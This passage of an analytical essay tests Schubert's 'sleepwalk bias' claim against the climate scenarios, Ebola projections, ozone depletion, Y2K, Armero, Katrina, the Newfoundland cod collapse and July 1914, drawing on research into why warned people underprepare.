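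He treated a scenario without climate policy as a forecast, then counted the effects of climate policy as evidence against the forecast. Cheap renewables are partly a result of policy too, since governments subsidised solar and wind power for years before they could compete. But the response doesn't explain all of the gap between RCP8.5 and actual emissions. If Hausfather and Peters are right about coal, emissions would probably have stayed below that pathway even with little climate policy.

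The lower end of the range has also changed. The World Climate Research Programme's *CMIP7 scenarios explainer* says that the lowest new pathway no longer keeps warming below 1.5°C. It also says that the highest could still bring more than 4°C by 2100, because scientists don't know exactly how strongly the climate will react. The old worst case is therefore no longer plausible because governments have acted, but they have done too little to keep the old best case possible.

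The UN Environment Programme's latest estimates, from October 2026, fit this picture. Warming could reach 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies, 2.6°C if countries also keep their latest pledges, and about 2.1°C if they meet their net-zero targets as well, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). When governments adopted the Paris climate agreement in 2015, the projections were 3 to 3.5°C, according to Tạp chí Môi trường's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*.

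Emissions grew by 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 and have grown by 0.8% a year since 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). If they had kept growing at the old rate, they would have reached about 64 billion tonnes in 2025 instead of 58.4 billion. Not all of the difference is due to climate policy, because a pandemic and slower economic growth also reduced emissions. The 2025 figure is still roughly a record. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 others added 7.2 billion, according to the UNEP summary reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

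A response can also weaken. UNEP's outlook for 2026 is worse than the previous year's, partly because the United States left the Paris agreement and partly because researchers revised past emissions upwards, as Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century* (2026) explains. The United States also added more emissions in 2025 than any other country. Someone who accused climate forecasters of sleepwalk bias in 2015 would have been right that governments would act, but wrong if they had also predicted that governments would do enough to stay below 1.5°C.

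UNEP's figure of 2.8°C also holds part of human behaviour fixed, because it assumes that governments will keep their current policies and adopt no new ones. It is a conditional forecast, and reading it as the warming to expect in 2100 would repeat the mistake people made with RCP8.5.

### Why trends are easier to model than reactions

Besides the extra effort that Schubert blamed, these forecasters were hampered by having data on the trend but almost none on the reaction. Malthus could take his doubling time from American population counts, and the CDC could estimate the growth of Ebola from weekly reports. But Malthus had no comparable record from which to predict how many children prosperous families would want two centuries later, and the CDC had none from which to predict when Liberians would change the way they buried their dead.

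Forecasters who try to include people's response have to assume how quickly it will happen. *Ebola cases and health system demand in Liberia*, a modelling paper from the autumn of 2014, let the rates of hospital admission and safe burial change over time, which Meltzer and colleagues had not done in their baseline, but the modellers still had to choose how fast those rates would change.

When the CDC updated its projections in January 2015, it added lower and upper bounds for a stronger or weaker response. It based them on one Liberian county where average daily cases fell 20% in October, from 15 to 12, and halved that percentage to be cautious. For the lower bound, it assumed that 10% of the patients without isolation would move to safer settings every 30 days, and for the upper bound, that 10% would move the other way. For Sierra Leone this gave a range of 13,500 to 20,100 reported cases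 by 20 March. The World Health Organization's count at that time was about 11,800, below the lower bound.

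## Ozone depletion and the Y2K bug, two dangers seen and averted

When Schubert cites an averted disaster, he assumes that the danger was real and that people's response prevented it. Ozone depletion and the Y2K bug are good cases for checking both assumptions, because in each, governments and companies acted on a warning for years and the disaster didn't come. Atmospheric scientists have simulated what would have happened to the ozone layer without any action. Nobody did the equivalent for Y2K, and people still disagree about whether the world's computers needed such expensive repairs.

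### From a hypothesis to a treaty

In the early 1970s manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in spray cans, refrigerators, air conditioners and foam because these gases don't burn, aren't poisonous and hardly react with anything. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out that CFCs drift up unchanged into the stratosphere, where ozone, a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule, absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. At that height the light is strong enough to split CFC molecules and free their chlorine. A chlorine atom pulls one oxygen atom off an ozone molecule, loses it to a free oxygen atom, and can then react with another ozone molecule. It can destroy tens of thousands of them before it ends up in a stable compound.

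American consumers reacted before their government did. Sales of spray cans fell, and in 1975 the household-products company Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs. In 1978 federal agencies banned CFCs from nearly all spray cans, which had accounted for roughly half of American CFC use, and Canada, Sweden and Norway introduced similar bans. These governments acted before anyone had measured any loss of ozone.

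Then the response stalled. DuPont, the American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, argued that regulators should wait for proof. In 1980 producers and users formed a lobby group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to resist further limits. DuPont also cut back its search for substitutes, which would have cost more than CFCs and had no market without regulation. The science seemed to support waiting, because reports for the US National Academy of Sciences lowered the estimate of eventual ozone loss from about 16% in 1979 to 2 to 4% in 1984. Makers of refrigerators, foam and electronics used more CFCs each year, and by the mid-1980s world production was back near its 1974 level. In 1984 there was good evidence for a forecast that the world would do little more about CFCs.

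In May 1985 Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s. No model had predicted this. According to the UN's Ozone Secretariat, the loss occurs because a ring of strong winds traps very cold air over Antarctica in winter and spring. Clouds form in this air and greatly speed up the destruction of ozone by chlorine.

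Governments had signed a convention in Vienna two months before the discovery, but it contained no limits on CFCs. On 16 September 1987, in Montreal, 24 countries and the European Community agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Scientists had not yet settled what caused the ozone hole. NASA aircraft were still flying through it that month, and the measurements that tied the loss to chlorine came out after the signing. In March 1988 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

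The 1987 terms would not have saved the ozone layer, because chlorine would have kept building up even if every country had complied. Governments agreed in London in 1990 to end CFC production by 2000, and in Copenhagen two years later they moved the deadline for rich countries to 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010. The treaty has since been extended to the chemicals that replaced CFCs. Manufacturers switched first to hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage to ozone, and then to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do none. But HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, as the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) points out, so governments agreed in Kigali in 2016 to reduce those as well.

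### The world avoided

Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, used a computer model to estimate what the treaty had prevented. The model links atmospheric chemistry, sunlight and winds, so a loss of ozone changes temperature and air flow, which in turn change the ozone. The simulation let production of ozone-depleting substances grow by 3% a year, as if no government had ever regulated them. In it, 17% of the world's 1980 ozone is gone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. The polar holes, which in reality open for a few months, last all year.

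In the tropics, by contrast, *What would have happened to the ozone layer* shows ozone in the lower stratosphere staying constant until about 2053 and then collapsing to almost nothing by 2058. It collapses because the air there has become cold enough for the same kind of reactions that open the Antarctic hole. By 2060, summer levels of the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn have more than doubled in the northern middle latitudes, where most Europeans and North Americans live.

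*It's official*, a post on a geology blog, notes that the simulation leaves out two effects. The extra CFCs, which are greenhouse gases, would have warmed the sea surface, and more ultraviolet light would have changed the chemistry of the lower atmosphere. Neither omission casts doubt on the basic result, which follows from reactions that chemists have measured in the laboratory and in the Antarctic sky.

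The simulation's assumptions about people are a larger source of uncertainty. Growth of 3% a year is modest compared with the boom before 1974, but from 1980 to 2065 it would multiply production twelvefold. Governments would have had to do nothing even as the polar holes became permanent. The 67% is therefore a warning, and would be a poor prediction of a world in which the Montreal talks had merely failed, because governments would probably have acted later.

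Acting later would still have meant serious damage, because some CFCs stay in the air for about a century. Roughly half of the CFC-12, once the standard refrigerant, would remain 70 years after the last leak. The simulation's 17% ozone loss by 2020 requires only 33 more years of inaction after 1987, which is easier to believe, and most of that loss would have lasted for decades whatever people did next. So the danger was real, and the response prevented a large part of the harm, though nobody can say exactly how much.

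The real ozone layer is recovering slowly. The last complete official assessment, from 2022, found that atmospheric levels of the substances the treaty controls were falling, according to *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) from NOAA, the American agency for the oceans and the atmosphere. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that, if current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 in most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The full report of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

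One year's ozone hole is weak evidence of the trend. The 2025 hole was small, but the 2026 hole peaked at 10.5 million square miles, the seventh largest since satellite monitoring began in 1979. Scientists attribute its size mainly to unusually strong and persistent winds around Antarctica. Paul Newman, who led the 2009 study, estimated that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if chemical levels had been the same as in 2000 (The Pulse of NH, *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, 2026).

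The recovery may also take longer than the official dates suggest. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) explain in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that the treaty exempts ozone-depleting substances used as raw material for other chemicals because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would escape. The negotiators also expected this use to decline, but Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that it has grown by 163% since 2000 and that about 3.6% escapes. Emissions are therefore about 19 times what they would be at the assumed leak rate and the 2000 level of use. Reimann and colleagues calculate that this could delay recovery in the middle latitudes by seven years, to about 2073. Their date without the delay, about 2066, is already later than the official 2040, so they evidently measure recovery differently, and the delay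 matters more than the date. The negotiators' mistake was the opposite of sleepwalk bias, because they were too hopeful about what industry would do without a rule.

### Why ozone was easier to act on

Scientists could measure the problem because, according to WMO's *Expanding the Watch*, they had set up a worldwide network for observing ozone in 1957. By 1985 the Halley Bay team had almost three decades of readings. The same kind of monitoring later helped enforce the treaty. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising although countries declared almost no production. Other researchers traced much of the rise to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again.

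Few companies made CFCs, so governments had few to regulate, and CFCs earned DuPont only a small share of its revenue. DuPont could also hope to sell the replacements, and in 1986 it said that it could develop them within about five years if regulation created a market. Substitutes for spray cans were already cheap in the 1970s, which helps explain why the first bans came so easily. For refrigerators and air conditioners, companies knew of promising chemicals but didn't sell them, and the treaty gave them a reason to start. Governments therefore decided to act before substitutes were on sale for half the problem, which people sometimes overlook when they call the ozone case easy because substitutes existed.

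The treaty also solved much of the free-rider problem. Members could not trade CFCs with countries that stayed outside, so a country that refused to join risked losing its supply and its customers. Poorer countries received ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, money from a fund that richer countries paid into. China and India had objected that they would be paying for a problem others had caused, and they joined after governments agreed on the fund. Every country has now ratified the treaty.

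None of this made success certain. Richard Stolarski, one of Newman's co-authors, told NASA Earth Observatory that he hadn't expected the treaty to work as well as it has and had been "pretty naive about the politics". By his own account, he had underestimated how well governments would respond, which is the error Schubert describes. But this is one scientist's memory, and no one appears to have collected forecasts from the 1980s to see how many of his colleagues made the same error.

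### The two-digit date

Early programmers saved scarce memory by storing years as two digits, so 1965 became 65. Many assumed their programs would be replaced long before 2000. Subtracting two such dates works until the century ends. In 1999 a program calculates the age of someone born in 1935 as 99 minus 35, or 64. In 2000 it calculates 0 minus 35, or −35, which might stop a pension, trigger an error or pass unnoticed into another calculation.

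To repair a program, someone had to find every date in it and expand the year to four digits with the right century. The New York Review of Books called this simple in concept but huge and tedious in practice, because programmers had hidden dates in many obscure ways. A cheaper method left the two digits alone and told the program to read low numbers as years in the 2000s, which only postponed the problem. Testers then set the clocks of copied systems forward to the last minutes of 1999 and watched what happened. Their greatest worry was embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, medical devices and factory controls. The world had some 50 billion microchips, and finding out how many would mishandle the date was nearly impossible.

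The economist John Quiggin (2004) describes and attacks the response to the Y2K bug in *The Y2K scare*. In February 1998 President Clinton created a council to coordinate American preparations, and in January 1999 it added a group of more than 20 heads of large companies and public bodies. The council also ran "action weeks" for the country's 23 million small businesses. American stock exchanges and brokers rehearsed the date change together in spring 1999 by trading on simulated days around New Year. Australia's federal government budgeted A$544 million, and other English-speaking countries ran similar programmes.

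Estimates of the total cost of Y2K preparations vary widely. Quiggin cites A$12 billion for Australia and as much as US$500 billion for the world, which would be about 1.5% of world output in 1999. He suspects that the Australian figure is too high, because the federal government accounted for little of it despite preparing more systematically than anyone else. The totals also include new computers that companies would have bought within a few years anyway.

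The computers mostly kept working on 1 January 2000. Australia and New Zealand, among the first countries to reach the new year, reported nothing worse than a bus ticket machine that printed the wrong date. Some failures elsewhere were more serious:

- About 10,000 card machines in British shops stopped working on 28 December 1999 because they looked several days ahead.
- Monitoring equipment at Japanese nuclear plants malfunctioned without endangering anyone.
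- The United States lost part of its ability to process spy satellite data for some days.
- A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women from January to May 2000. It gave more than 150 of them wrong estimates of their risk of having a child with Down's syndrome.

### Whether the repairs were needed

Quiggin accepts that the repairs prevented some relatively minor problems, but he thinks that most of the money went to waste. In his view, all but a few critical systems should have been left to "fix on failure", which means waiting for a program to break and then repairing it. He had made this case in newspaper columns before 2000, including one in September 1999 headed "Y2k bug may never bite", so he wasn't judging only with hindsight.

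He first argues that society was already used to unreliable computers. Engineers give dangerous systems independent backups or design them to fail safely, like a railway crossing barrier that drops when it loses power. They also don't let such systems depend on dates, because changing a battery can reset the clock. Leap years had also caused errors for decades without any reported disasters.

Quiggin also argues that events in 1999 should have reassured people. In *An echo of Y2K*, posted on the blog Crooked Timber under the name John Q (2009), he writes that many organisations began their financial year 2000 in April or July 1999, before they had finished their repairs. Gartner, a consultancy that had done much to raise the alarm, estimated that 35% of failures would come during 1999, 10% on 1 January and 55% over the rest of 2000. Since no failures of critical systems had been reported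 in 1999, Quiggin concludes that the best estimate for 2000 was zero even if the repairs had stopped.

This goes a little too far. If the expected number of critical failures in 1999 had been three, there would still have been a 5% chance of seeing none, so that result fits any expected number up to about three. By Gartner's proportions, 2000 could then have brought up to about six. Accounting programs also reach the new financial year before other software does, and many organisations had already repaired their most important systems by 1999. Even so, a handful of critical failures would have been far less than the collapse that some people were storing food for.

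Quiggin's strongest evidence comes from places where people did little to prepare. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. Almost nobody in Eastern Europe prepared, and many small businesses everywhere had done nothing. In November 1999 a British business group, Taskforce 2000, advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. None of these places had noticeably more trouble than the United States. This is like comparing towns that received a forecast about their dam with towns where the letter got lost, and finding that the towns without the letter did just as well.

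John Koskinen, who led the American council, defended the programmes by saying that the work in well-prepared countries had also helped those that had not prepared. For example, when a software company in California repaired its accounting package, its customers in Milan benefited too. If he is right, Italy avoided trouble because others had already made the repairs. Quiggin answers that this doesn't fit the official story, in which organisations had to check vast numbers of individual devices, and asks why Australia didn't save its money and wait for free repairs as well.

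Both have a point, because they are talking about different kinds of software. Free repairs spread through standard packages with thousands of users, but not to the programs that a bank or a welfare agency had written for itself over 30 years, and the United States and Britain had many of these. Italy's experience therefore counts heavily against the device-by-device checks and much less against the repairs to old custom programs. Quiggin finds it absurd to call Italy too backward for the bug to matter, since old systems should have been the most vulnerable. His argument holds only if Italy had as many old systems as the United States and Britain, which he doesn't show.

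Another reply is that late repairs also helped, and surveys from 1998 or early 1999 couldn't include them. Quiggin himself says that Italy repaired its critical systems and that foreign pressure modestly sped up work in other countries. But late repairs can't explain Eastern Europe, where the United States and Australia quietly dropped some of their plans to evacuate embassy staff even though the countries concerned had made little extra effort in the meantime.

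The defenders can also point to faults that surfaced before the deadline. The American council reported surveys in which more than 70% of companies said they had already experienced Y2K glitches. It took the glitches as evidence that the bug was everywhere, but also acknowledged that companies had fixed most of them without the public noticing, which is how fix on failure is supposed to work. A reader who had worked on the repairs commented under Quiggin's *Y2K* that testers had found real problems and that parts of Australia's welfare system might have crashed without their work. This is only an anecdote, and it supports both sides, because he thought programmers would have needed only hours or days to correct the faults.

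Whether to repair a system beforehand depends on what it costs to check, how likely it is to fail and how much damage a failure would do. Suppose a check costs $100,000 and the system has a 2% chance of failing. If a failure would cost $1 million, the expected loss is $20,000, so waiting is cheaper. If a failure would leave a million pensioners without money and cost $50 million, the expected loss is $1 million, so checking is cheaper. For thousands of ordinary systems this reasoning supports Quiggin, but for a bank's central ledger it supports the people who paid for repairs.

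Fix on failure also assumes that someone notices the failure. The Sheffield computer produced plausible numbers for almost five months, and by the time the hospital found the fault, some women had made decisions about their pregnancies based on wrong results. A wrong number that looks right can do harm for much longer than an obvious fault, such as a payroll program printing nonsense, which gets repaired the same afternoon.

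Nobody has measured how many systems were of each kind. Quiggin complains that Australia published only a 17-page report on its programme, without comparing costs and benefits, and that the American council's final report ran to about 30 pages, mostly on its own activities. In the 2005 journal version, he calls most of the spending "unproductive or, at least, misdirected". Writing as John Q (2006), in *The misallocation of scepticism*, he adds that companies scrapped valuable equipment too early. But the New Zealand columnist Keith Rankin argued in *Rankin On Thursday* (2000), within a week of the date change, that the benefits had exceeded the costs. The quiet New Year is consistent with both views. Officials took it as proof of success, and they may be right, but they could have said the same if the danger had been small. The critics may have fallen for the preparedness paradox, in which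 successful prevention makes the danger look as if it was never serious.

### What the two cases say about people's response

The ozone case supports both parts of Schubert's claim. Governments responded to a danger that was only a calculation at first, and without their response the loss would have been many times greater. The case is weaker evidence that forecasters are biased. The official estimates of 1984 understated the loss of ozone because they missed the Antarctic hole, while Stolarski was too pessimistic about politics. A forecaster who made both mistakes could have been roughly right about the ozone layer by accident.

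Y2K shows that people can respond to a warning on an enormous scale, but it is only weak evidence that they averted a catastrophe. Had nobody fixed the bug, the most likely result would have been a bad few months for some large organisations, with a few serious failures and many irritating ones. The forecasters who were most wrong made different mistakes. Those who told travellers to avoid Italy and planned evacuations from Eastern Europe correctly expected these countries to do little about the bug, but overrated the damage it would do. Those who expected civilisation to collapse even in the United States may have underrated the repairs, overrated the bug or both. American officials allowed for the repairs and correctly predicted only minor disruption.

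Quiggin's explanation for the Y2K spending is more relevant to other dangers than the bug itself is. A manager who recommended waiting would gain little if he was right and take the blame if anything failed, and in the United States he could also be sued. Overspending carried hardly any risk, because he could always credit the quiet outcome to his own precautions. Quiggin thinks this is why English-speaking countries, where courts award damages more readily, did far more than Italy. CFC producers had the opposite incentive for most of the ozone story, because they earned money from CFCs and would not have to pay for anyone's skin cancer. They changed their position only when they came to expect regulation. Y2K also had the advantage of a deadline that everybody knew, which few other dangers have and advanced AI may lack.

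## Disasters that were foreseen and not prevented

In 1985 Colombian geologists knew what an eruption of the volcano Nevado del Ruiz could do to the town of Armero, but unlike the people who worked on the Y2K bug, they couldn't give a date. About 23,000 people died when it erupted. Clear warnings also failed, each time for a different reason, before the flooding of New Orleans in 2005, the closure of Newfoundland's cod fishery in 1992 and, more arguably, the outbreak of war in 1914.

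### Armero

Armero stood on debris from old mudflows, some 70 kilometres downstream from the volcano's ice-capped summit. An eruption melts ice, and the meltwater picks up soil and rock as it rushes down the valleys. These mudflows, called lahars, overran the site in 1595 and 1845, killing hundreds of people each time, according to the US Geological Survey's *20th Century Volcanic Eruptions*. In the 140 quiet years that followed, people forgot the danger and rebuilt the town in the same place.

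Nevado del Ruiz became active again in late 1984. *The 1985 Nevado del Ruiz volcano catastrophe* (Voight 1990) describes a long period in which institutions doubted that the threat was serious. A steam explosion on 11 September 1985 ended their doubts, and officials and scientists began to prepare in earnest. About a month before the eruption, the state geological institute circulated a hazard map that showed the danger of mudflows in Armero's valley (US Geological Survey, *Nevado del Ruiz Volcano*). The final version by the institute's geologists, *Riesgo Volcanico Potencial del Volcan Nevado del Ruiz* (Cepeda, James and colleagues 1985), is dated 12 November, the day before the eruption.

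The government didn't evacuate the town. Voight concludes that it acted responsibly on the whole but would not accept the economic or political consequences of an early evacuation or a false alarm. He calls the catastrophe "a calculated risk", and the calculation wasn't absurd. Suppose geologists had put the chance of a deadly mudflow at 1% a week. Evacuating the whole town for a year would then have turned out to be unnecessary about six times in ten. A mudflow also takes more than two hours to reach Armero, so the residents could wait for an eruption and then walk to higher ground, losing one night's sleep, as long as somebody told them in time and they believed it.

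Nobody had tested that last step, and officials were due to review Armero's emergency plan two days after the eruption. Ash fell on the town on the evening of 13 November. One resident asked a priest for advice, and he told her to enjoy the beautiful show, according to PreventionWeb's *A lesson in vulnerability*. The National Research Council's *The Eruption of Nevado Del Ruiz Volcano* (1991) describes reports that the regional Red Cross ordered an evacuation by radio at about 7:30 p.m., apparently expecting local officials to carry it out. The investigators couldn't confirm that all the reported alerts were given. Heavy rain and thunder may have drowned out the volcano, and the storm kept cutting off the electricity.

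Nevado del Ruiz erupted a little after 9 p.m. Less than three hours later, the mudflow reached Armero and killed about 70% of the town's residents (Augliere 2016, *Nevado del Ruiz eruption triggers deadly lahars*). National officials had understood the warning and chosen to wait. That plan depended on the officials in Armero, who never recognised the risk, according to the National Research Council.

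### New Orleans

Much of New Orleans lies below sea level behind levees, which trap any water that gets over them. In September 1998 Hurricane Georges headed straight for the city and turned away at the last moment. Louisiana's emergency planners saw how unprepared they were, and in August 2000 they asked the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to pay for a plan. *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of a Senate committee's report on Katrina, describes what happened to this request. FEMA didn't respond at first. A new director promised support in 2001, but the work stopped and started as budgets ran short and FEMA moved staff to counterterrorism.

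When money finally arrived in 2004, the planners had so little time to spend it that they ran the exercise first, intending to write the plan from its results. In July, more than 300 federal, state and local officials worked through an imaginary storm named Hurricane Pam. In the scenario, 67,000 people died, the city was under water, and 200,000 to 300,000 survivors needed evacuation after the storm, far more than the state could manage.

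The organisers had dropped evacuation before landfall from the exercise to save money, because the state believed it already had a good plan for that. They postponed a follow-up meeting in September 2004 because FEMA couldn't find $15,000 for travel. In late July 2005 the planners agreed that agencies should have 600 buses and 1,200 drivers ready 50 hours before a storm arrived, and judged their transport planning "less than 10% done". The city's emergency chief told them he had reserved buses but lacked drivers.

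On 27 August 2005, two days before Hurricane Katrina came ashore, a contractor hurriedly delivered a draft of the transport plan. FEMA's briefing that morning predicted that Katrina would be worse than the hypothetical storm in its planning exercise. About 80% of New Orleans flooded, according to the National Hurricane Center. In 2023 the center lowered its count of Katrina's deaths in all states from over 1,800 to 1,392. Rescue crews carried thousands of people to dry ground but left many of them there for days without food or water, because nobody had arranged buses to take them further.

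Crews used the exercise's methods for search and rescue and for sorting the injured, and the House of Representatives' Select Committee on Katrina credited accurate weather forecasts with preventing more deaths. The scenario's death toll was still 48 times the real one. The scenario already included a large response. FEMA's *Hurricane Pam Exercise Concludes* (2004), a press release from the last day, mentions more than a million residents evacuating. The error must therefore lie mostly in assumptions unrelated to sleepwalk bias, such as how many of the people who stayed behind would drown. The planners were right, though, that government wouldn't be able to look after the survivors.

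### Newfoundland cod

The northern cod off Labrador and eastern Newfoundland had supported a fishery for about 500 years. The catch peaked at 800,000 tonnes in the late 1960s, when foreign trawlers took most of it. The stock of spawning fish fell from 1.6 million tonnes in 1962 to between 72,000 and 110,000 in 1992, according to The Independent's *Who Took the Fish from the Goddamn Water?*. Canada took control of the waters out to 200 nautical miles in 1977 and set catch limits meant to let the stock recover, so most Canadians expected more cod in the 1980s.

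Inshore fishermen, who worked from small boats near the coast, noticed that cod were getting harder to catch. Hutchings and Ferguson (2000), in *Temporal changes in harvesting dynamics of Canadian inshore fisheries*, found that between 1980 and 1991 the fishermen's reported catch for a given effort fell by 40% with traps and by 75% with gillnets. The fishermen were also using larger traps and finer nets and leaving them in the water for longer, so the number of fish near the coast had probably fallen even more. Trawlers offshore were still catching plenty, partly because the remaining cod gathered in dense schools that modern equipment could find. Government scientists relied heavily on the trawlers' catch rates and overestimated the stock, as biologists working for the inshore fishermen told them in 1986.

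In early 1989 the government's scientists concluded that the biologists had been right. Meeting the official target would require cutting the catch limit by 53%, from 266,000 tonnes to about 125,000. The fisheries minister, who had to consider the towns that depended on cod, cut it by 12%, to 235,000. In *Independent Review of the State of the Northern Cod Stock*, which the minister had commissioned, Harris (1990) urged him to reduce fishing at once. The limit was about 199,000 tonnes in 1990 and 190,000 in 1991.

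On 2 July 1992 the Canadian government closed the northern cod fishery, putting about 30,000 people out of work. It planned to lift the closure after two years but did so only in 2024. *The Northern Cod Crisis* (Emery 1992), a briefing for Canada's parliament, lists official reviews in 1982, 1989 and 1990, so the government had plenty of advice.

People still disagree about who was most at fault. Harris blamed weak science. In a thesis on the collapse, Chisholm argues that politicians deliberately misread weak science to justify having too many boats and fish plants. Natural causes, possibly including unusually cold water, may also have contributed, since offshore surveys found that the stock kept falling steeply after the boats had stopped fishing. Even so, three years before the collapse, the minister set a catch limit nearly twice as high as the one his scientists had calculated.

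### July 1914

On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. Over the next thirty-seven days, diplomats had several chances to prevent a war that would kill more than fifteen million people. Germany promised Austria-Hungary its support on 5 and 6 July. Austria-Hungary sent Serbia an ultimatum on 23 July and declared war on the 28th. Russia ordered a general mobilisation on the 30th, and by 4 August Germany, France and Britain were fighting too.

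In July 1914 the people in charge heard warnings of what a European war would do, and some gave such warnings themselves. On 23 July the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, told the Austrian ambassador that a war between four great powers would bring about the collapse of European credit and industry. Three days later he proposed a conference, which Germany turned down. Around 28 July Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, warned his chancellor that such a war would ruin the civilisation of almost all Europe for decades. Two days later he was pressing for mobilisation.

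Moltke could do both because he feared that Russia would gain an advantage if Germany waited. The other governments reasoned in much the same way, and each one's precautions alarmed the others. Like Merton's bank depositors, they brought on the disaster by trying to protect themselves against it. A stronger warning about the horrors of war would have helped only if it had also convinced each government that its rivals would hold back.

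The historian Christopher Clark ends *The Sleepwalkers* by calling the leaders of 1914 sleepwalkers, "watchful but unseeing", because they were blind to the horror they were about to cause. A reviewer in History Ireland objects that the title suggests dazed people stumbling into the unforeseen, while Clark's own account is full of highly watchful ones. The title better suits Barbara Tuchman's older book, *The Guns of August*, which a reviewer in the London Review of Books recalls had taught a generation of Americans that overwhelmed statesmen stumbled into the war.

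The reviewer's objection also applies to Schubert's use of "sleepwalking". Schubert gives the First World War as an example of conflict, one of his conditions for real sleepwalking. But leaders who see the danger and accept it because giving way looks worse are gambling, and a forecaster needs to model them differently from people who aren't paying attention.

### Why people who have been warned do too little

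In *Predictable surprises* (2008, first published in 2004), Bazerman and Watkins study crises that at least some people know about and that get worse over time, but that leaders don't treat as urgent. They blame three kinds of barrier. Psychological barriers include expecting things to turn out well and minding a loss today more than a larger one later. Organisational barriers arise when departments each know part of the problem and nobody puts the parts together. Political barriers arise when a small group that stands to lose from prevention lobbies against it.

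The cod limits fit the political barrier well, and both Armero and New Orleans fit the organisational one, since the people who understood the danger weren't the people who had to move the residents. The concept of a predictable surprise is less useful for forecasting because it covers only failures. The Y2K bug had all the same features before 2000, but it no longer counted after companies and governments repaired their computers. A collection of predictable surprises can therefore show how people fail to act on warnings, but not how often they fail.

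Robert Meyer and Howard Kunreuther, who study decisions about risk at the Wharton School in Philadelphia, concentrate on the psychology in *The Ostrich Paradox* (2017). They list six biases that lead people to prepare too little:

- myopia, or looking too short a time ahead when weighing the cost of protection;
- amnesia, or forgetting past disasters too quickly;
- optimism about one's own chances of loss;
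- inertia, or sticking with the status quo when unsure;
- simplification, or attending to only some of the relevant facts;
- herding, or copying what others do.

Amnesia describes Armero's return to the same site after 1845. Inertia describes a minister who starts from last year's catch limit and trims it. None of the six biases explains the outbreak of war in 1914 very well, because they describe how people deal with a hazard such as a flood, which does not react to what they do.

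Voters may not reward a democratic government for preparing for disasters. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared changes in federal disaster spending in American counties with changes in the vote for the president's party, across the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. A county that received $10 of relief per person instead of $1 gave the president's party about 0.8 percentage points more of the vote. At that rate, an extra vote costs about $27,000 in relief. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control, had no detectable effect on votes, even when the government started and finished the projects within one presidential term.

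Between 1985 and 2004 the US federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on preparedness. Preparedness spending fell from 28 cents per dollar of relief in the three years before the 1988 election to 5 cents in the three years before the 2004 election, the year before Hurricane Katrina. The 5 cents included new grants to fire departments that were mostly meant for terrorism.

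Healy and Malhotra also found that 1% more preparedness spending over two four-year election cycles was associated with 0.105% less damage in the next cycle. Damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle, so the saving is about $49.4 million for about $6.7 million in extra spending, or $7.37 per dollar. Because flood defences keep working after four years, Healy and Malhotra added the savings from later cycles, allowing for 6% depreciation and a 4% interest rate each year, and arrived at about $15 per dollar.

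The $15 figure is uncertain, though it is often quoted as exact. The standard error of Healy and Malhotra's estimate gives a range of about $1.60 to $13 for the first cycle alone, or roughly $3 to $27 in total. The figure is also an average, and they point out that the next dollar would save less if officials had already built the most useful projects. Even at the low end, preparedness would be a good investment, and the figures count only damage to property and crops, not lives.

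The explanation for this voting pattern is less settled. The preparedness paradox may contribute, since voters can't see the damage that a levee prevented. But visibility alone may not explain the pattern, because voters rewarded payments to individuals and gave no measurable credit for visible relief to whole communities, such as money to clear debris. They may simply like receiving cheques. Whether they would reward preparedness that came as a cheque, such as a grant to raise one's own house, is unknown, because the estimate for such grants is too imprecise to tell a large reward from none.

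### Warnings that stood out at the time

After a disaster, people can usually find a document that predicted it. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know how an event turned out judge that outcome to have been more likely than other people do, and believe they would have seen it coming. Roberta Wohlstetter argued in her 1962 study of Pearl Harbor that the signs of a Japanese attack look obvious once historians have separated them from the signs that pointed elsewhere, which officers in 1941 couldn't do. A fair test of whether a disaster was foreseen is therefore whether a specific warning that stood out from other advice reached someone who could act on it.

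The flooding of New Orleans in 2005 is the clearest case of a disaster that was foreseen and not prevented. Planners, journalists and scientists had described such a flood for years. *Scientific American* called the city "a disaster waiting to happen" in October 2001. In July 2004, more than a year before Hurricane Katrina, a FEMA press release described an exercise in which an imaginary storm sent water over the levees. But engineers overlooked the possibility that floodwalls could fail before water reached their tops, as a few did, according to the National Hurricane Center. The exercise assumed that the walls would hold until water poured over them.

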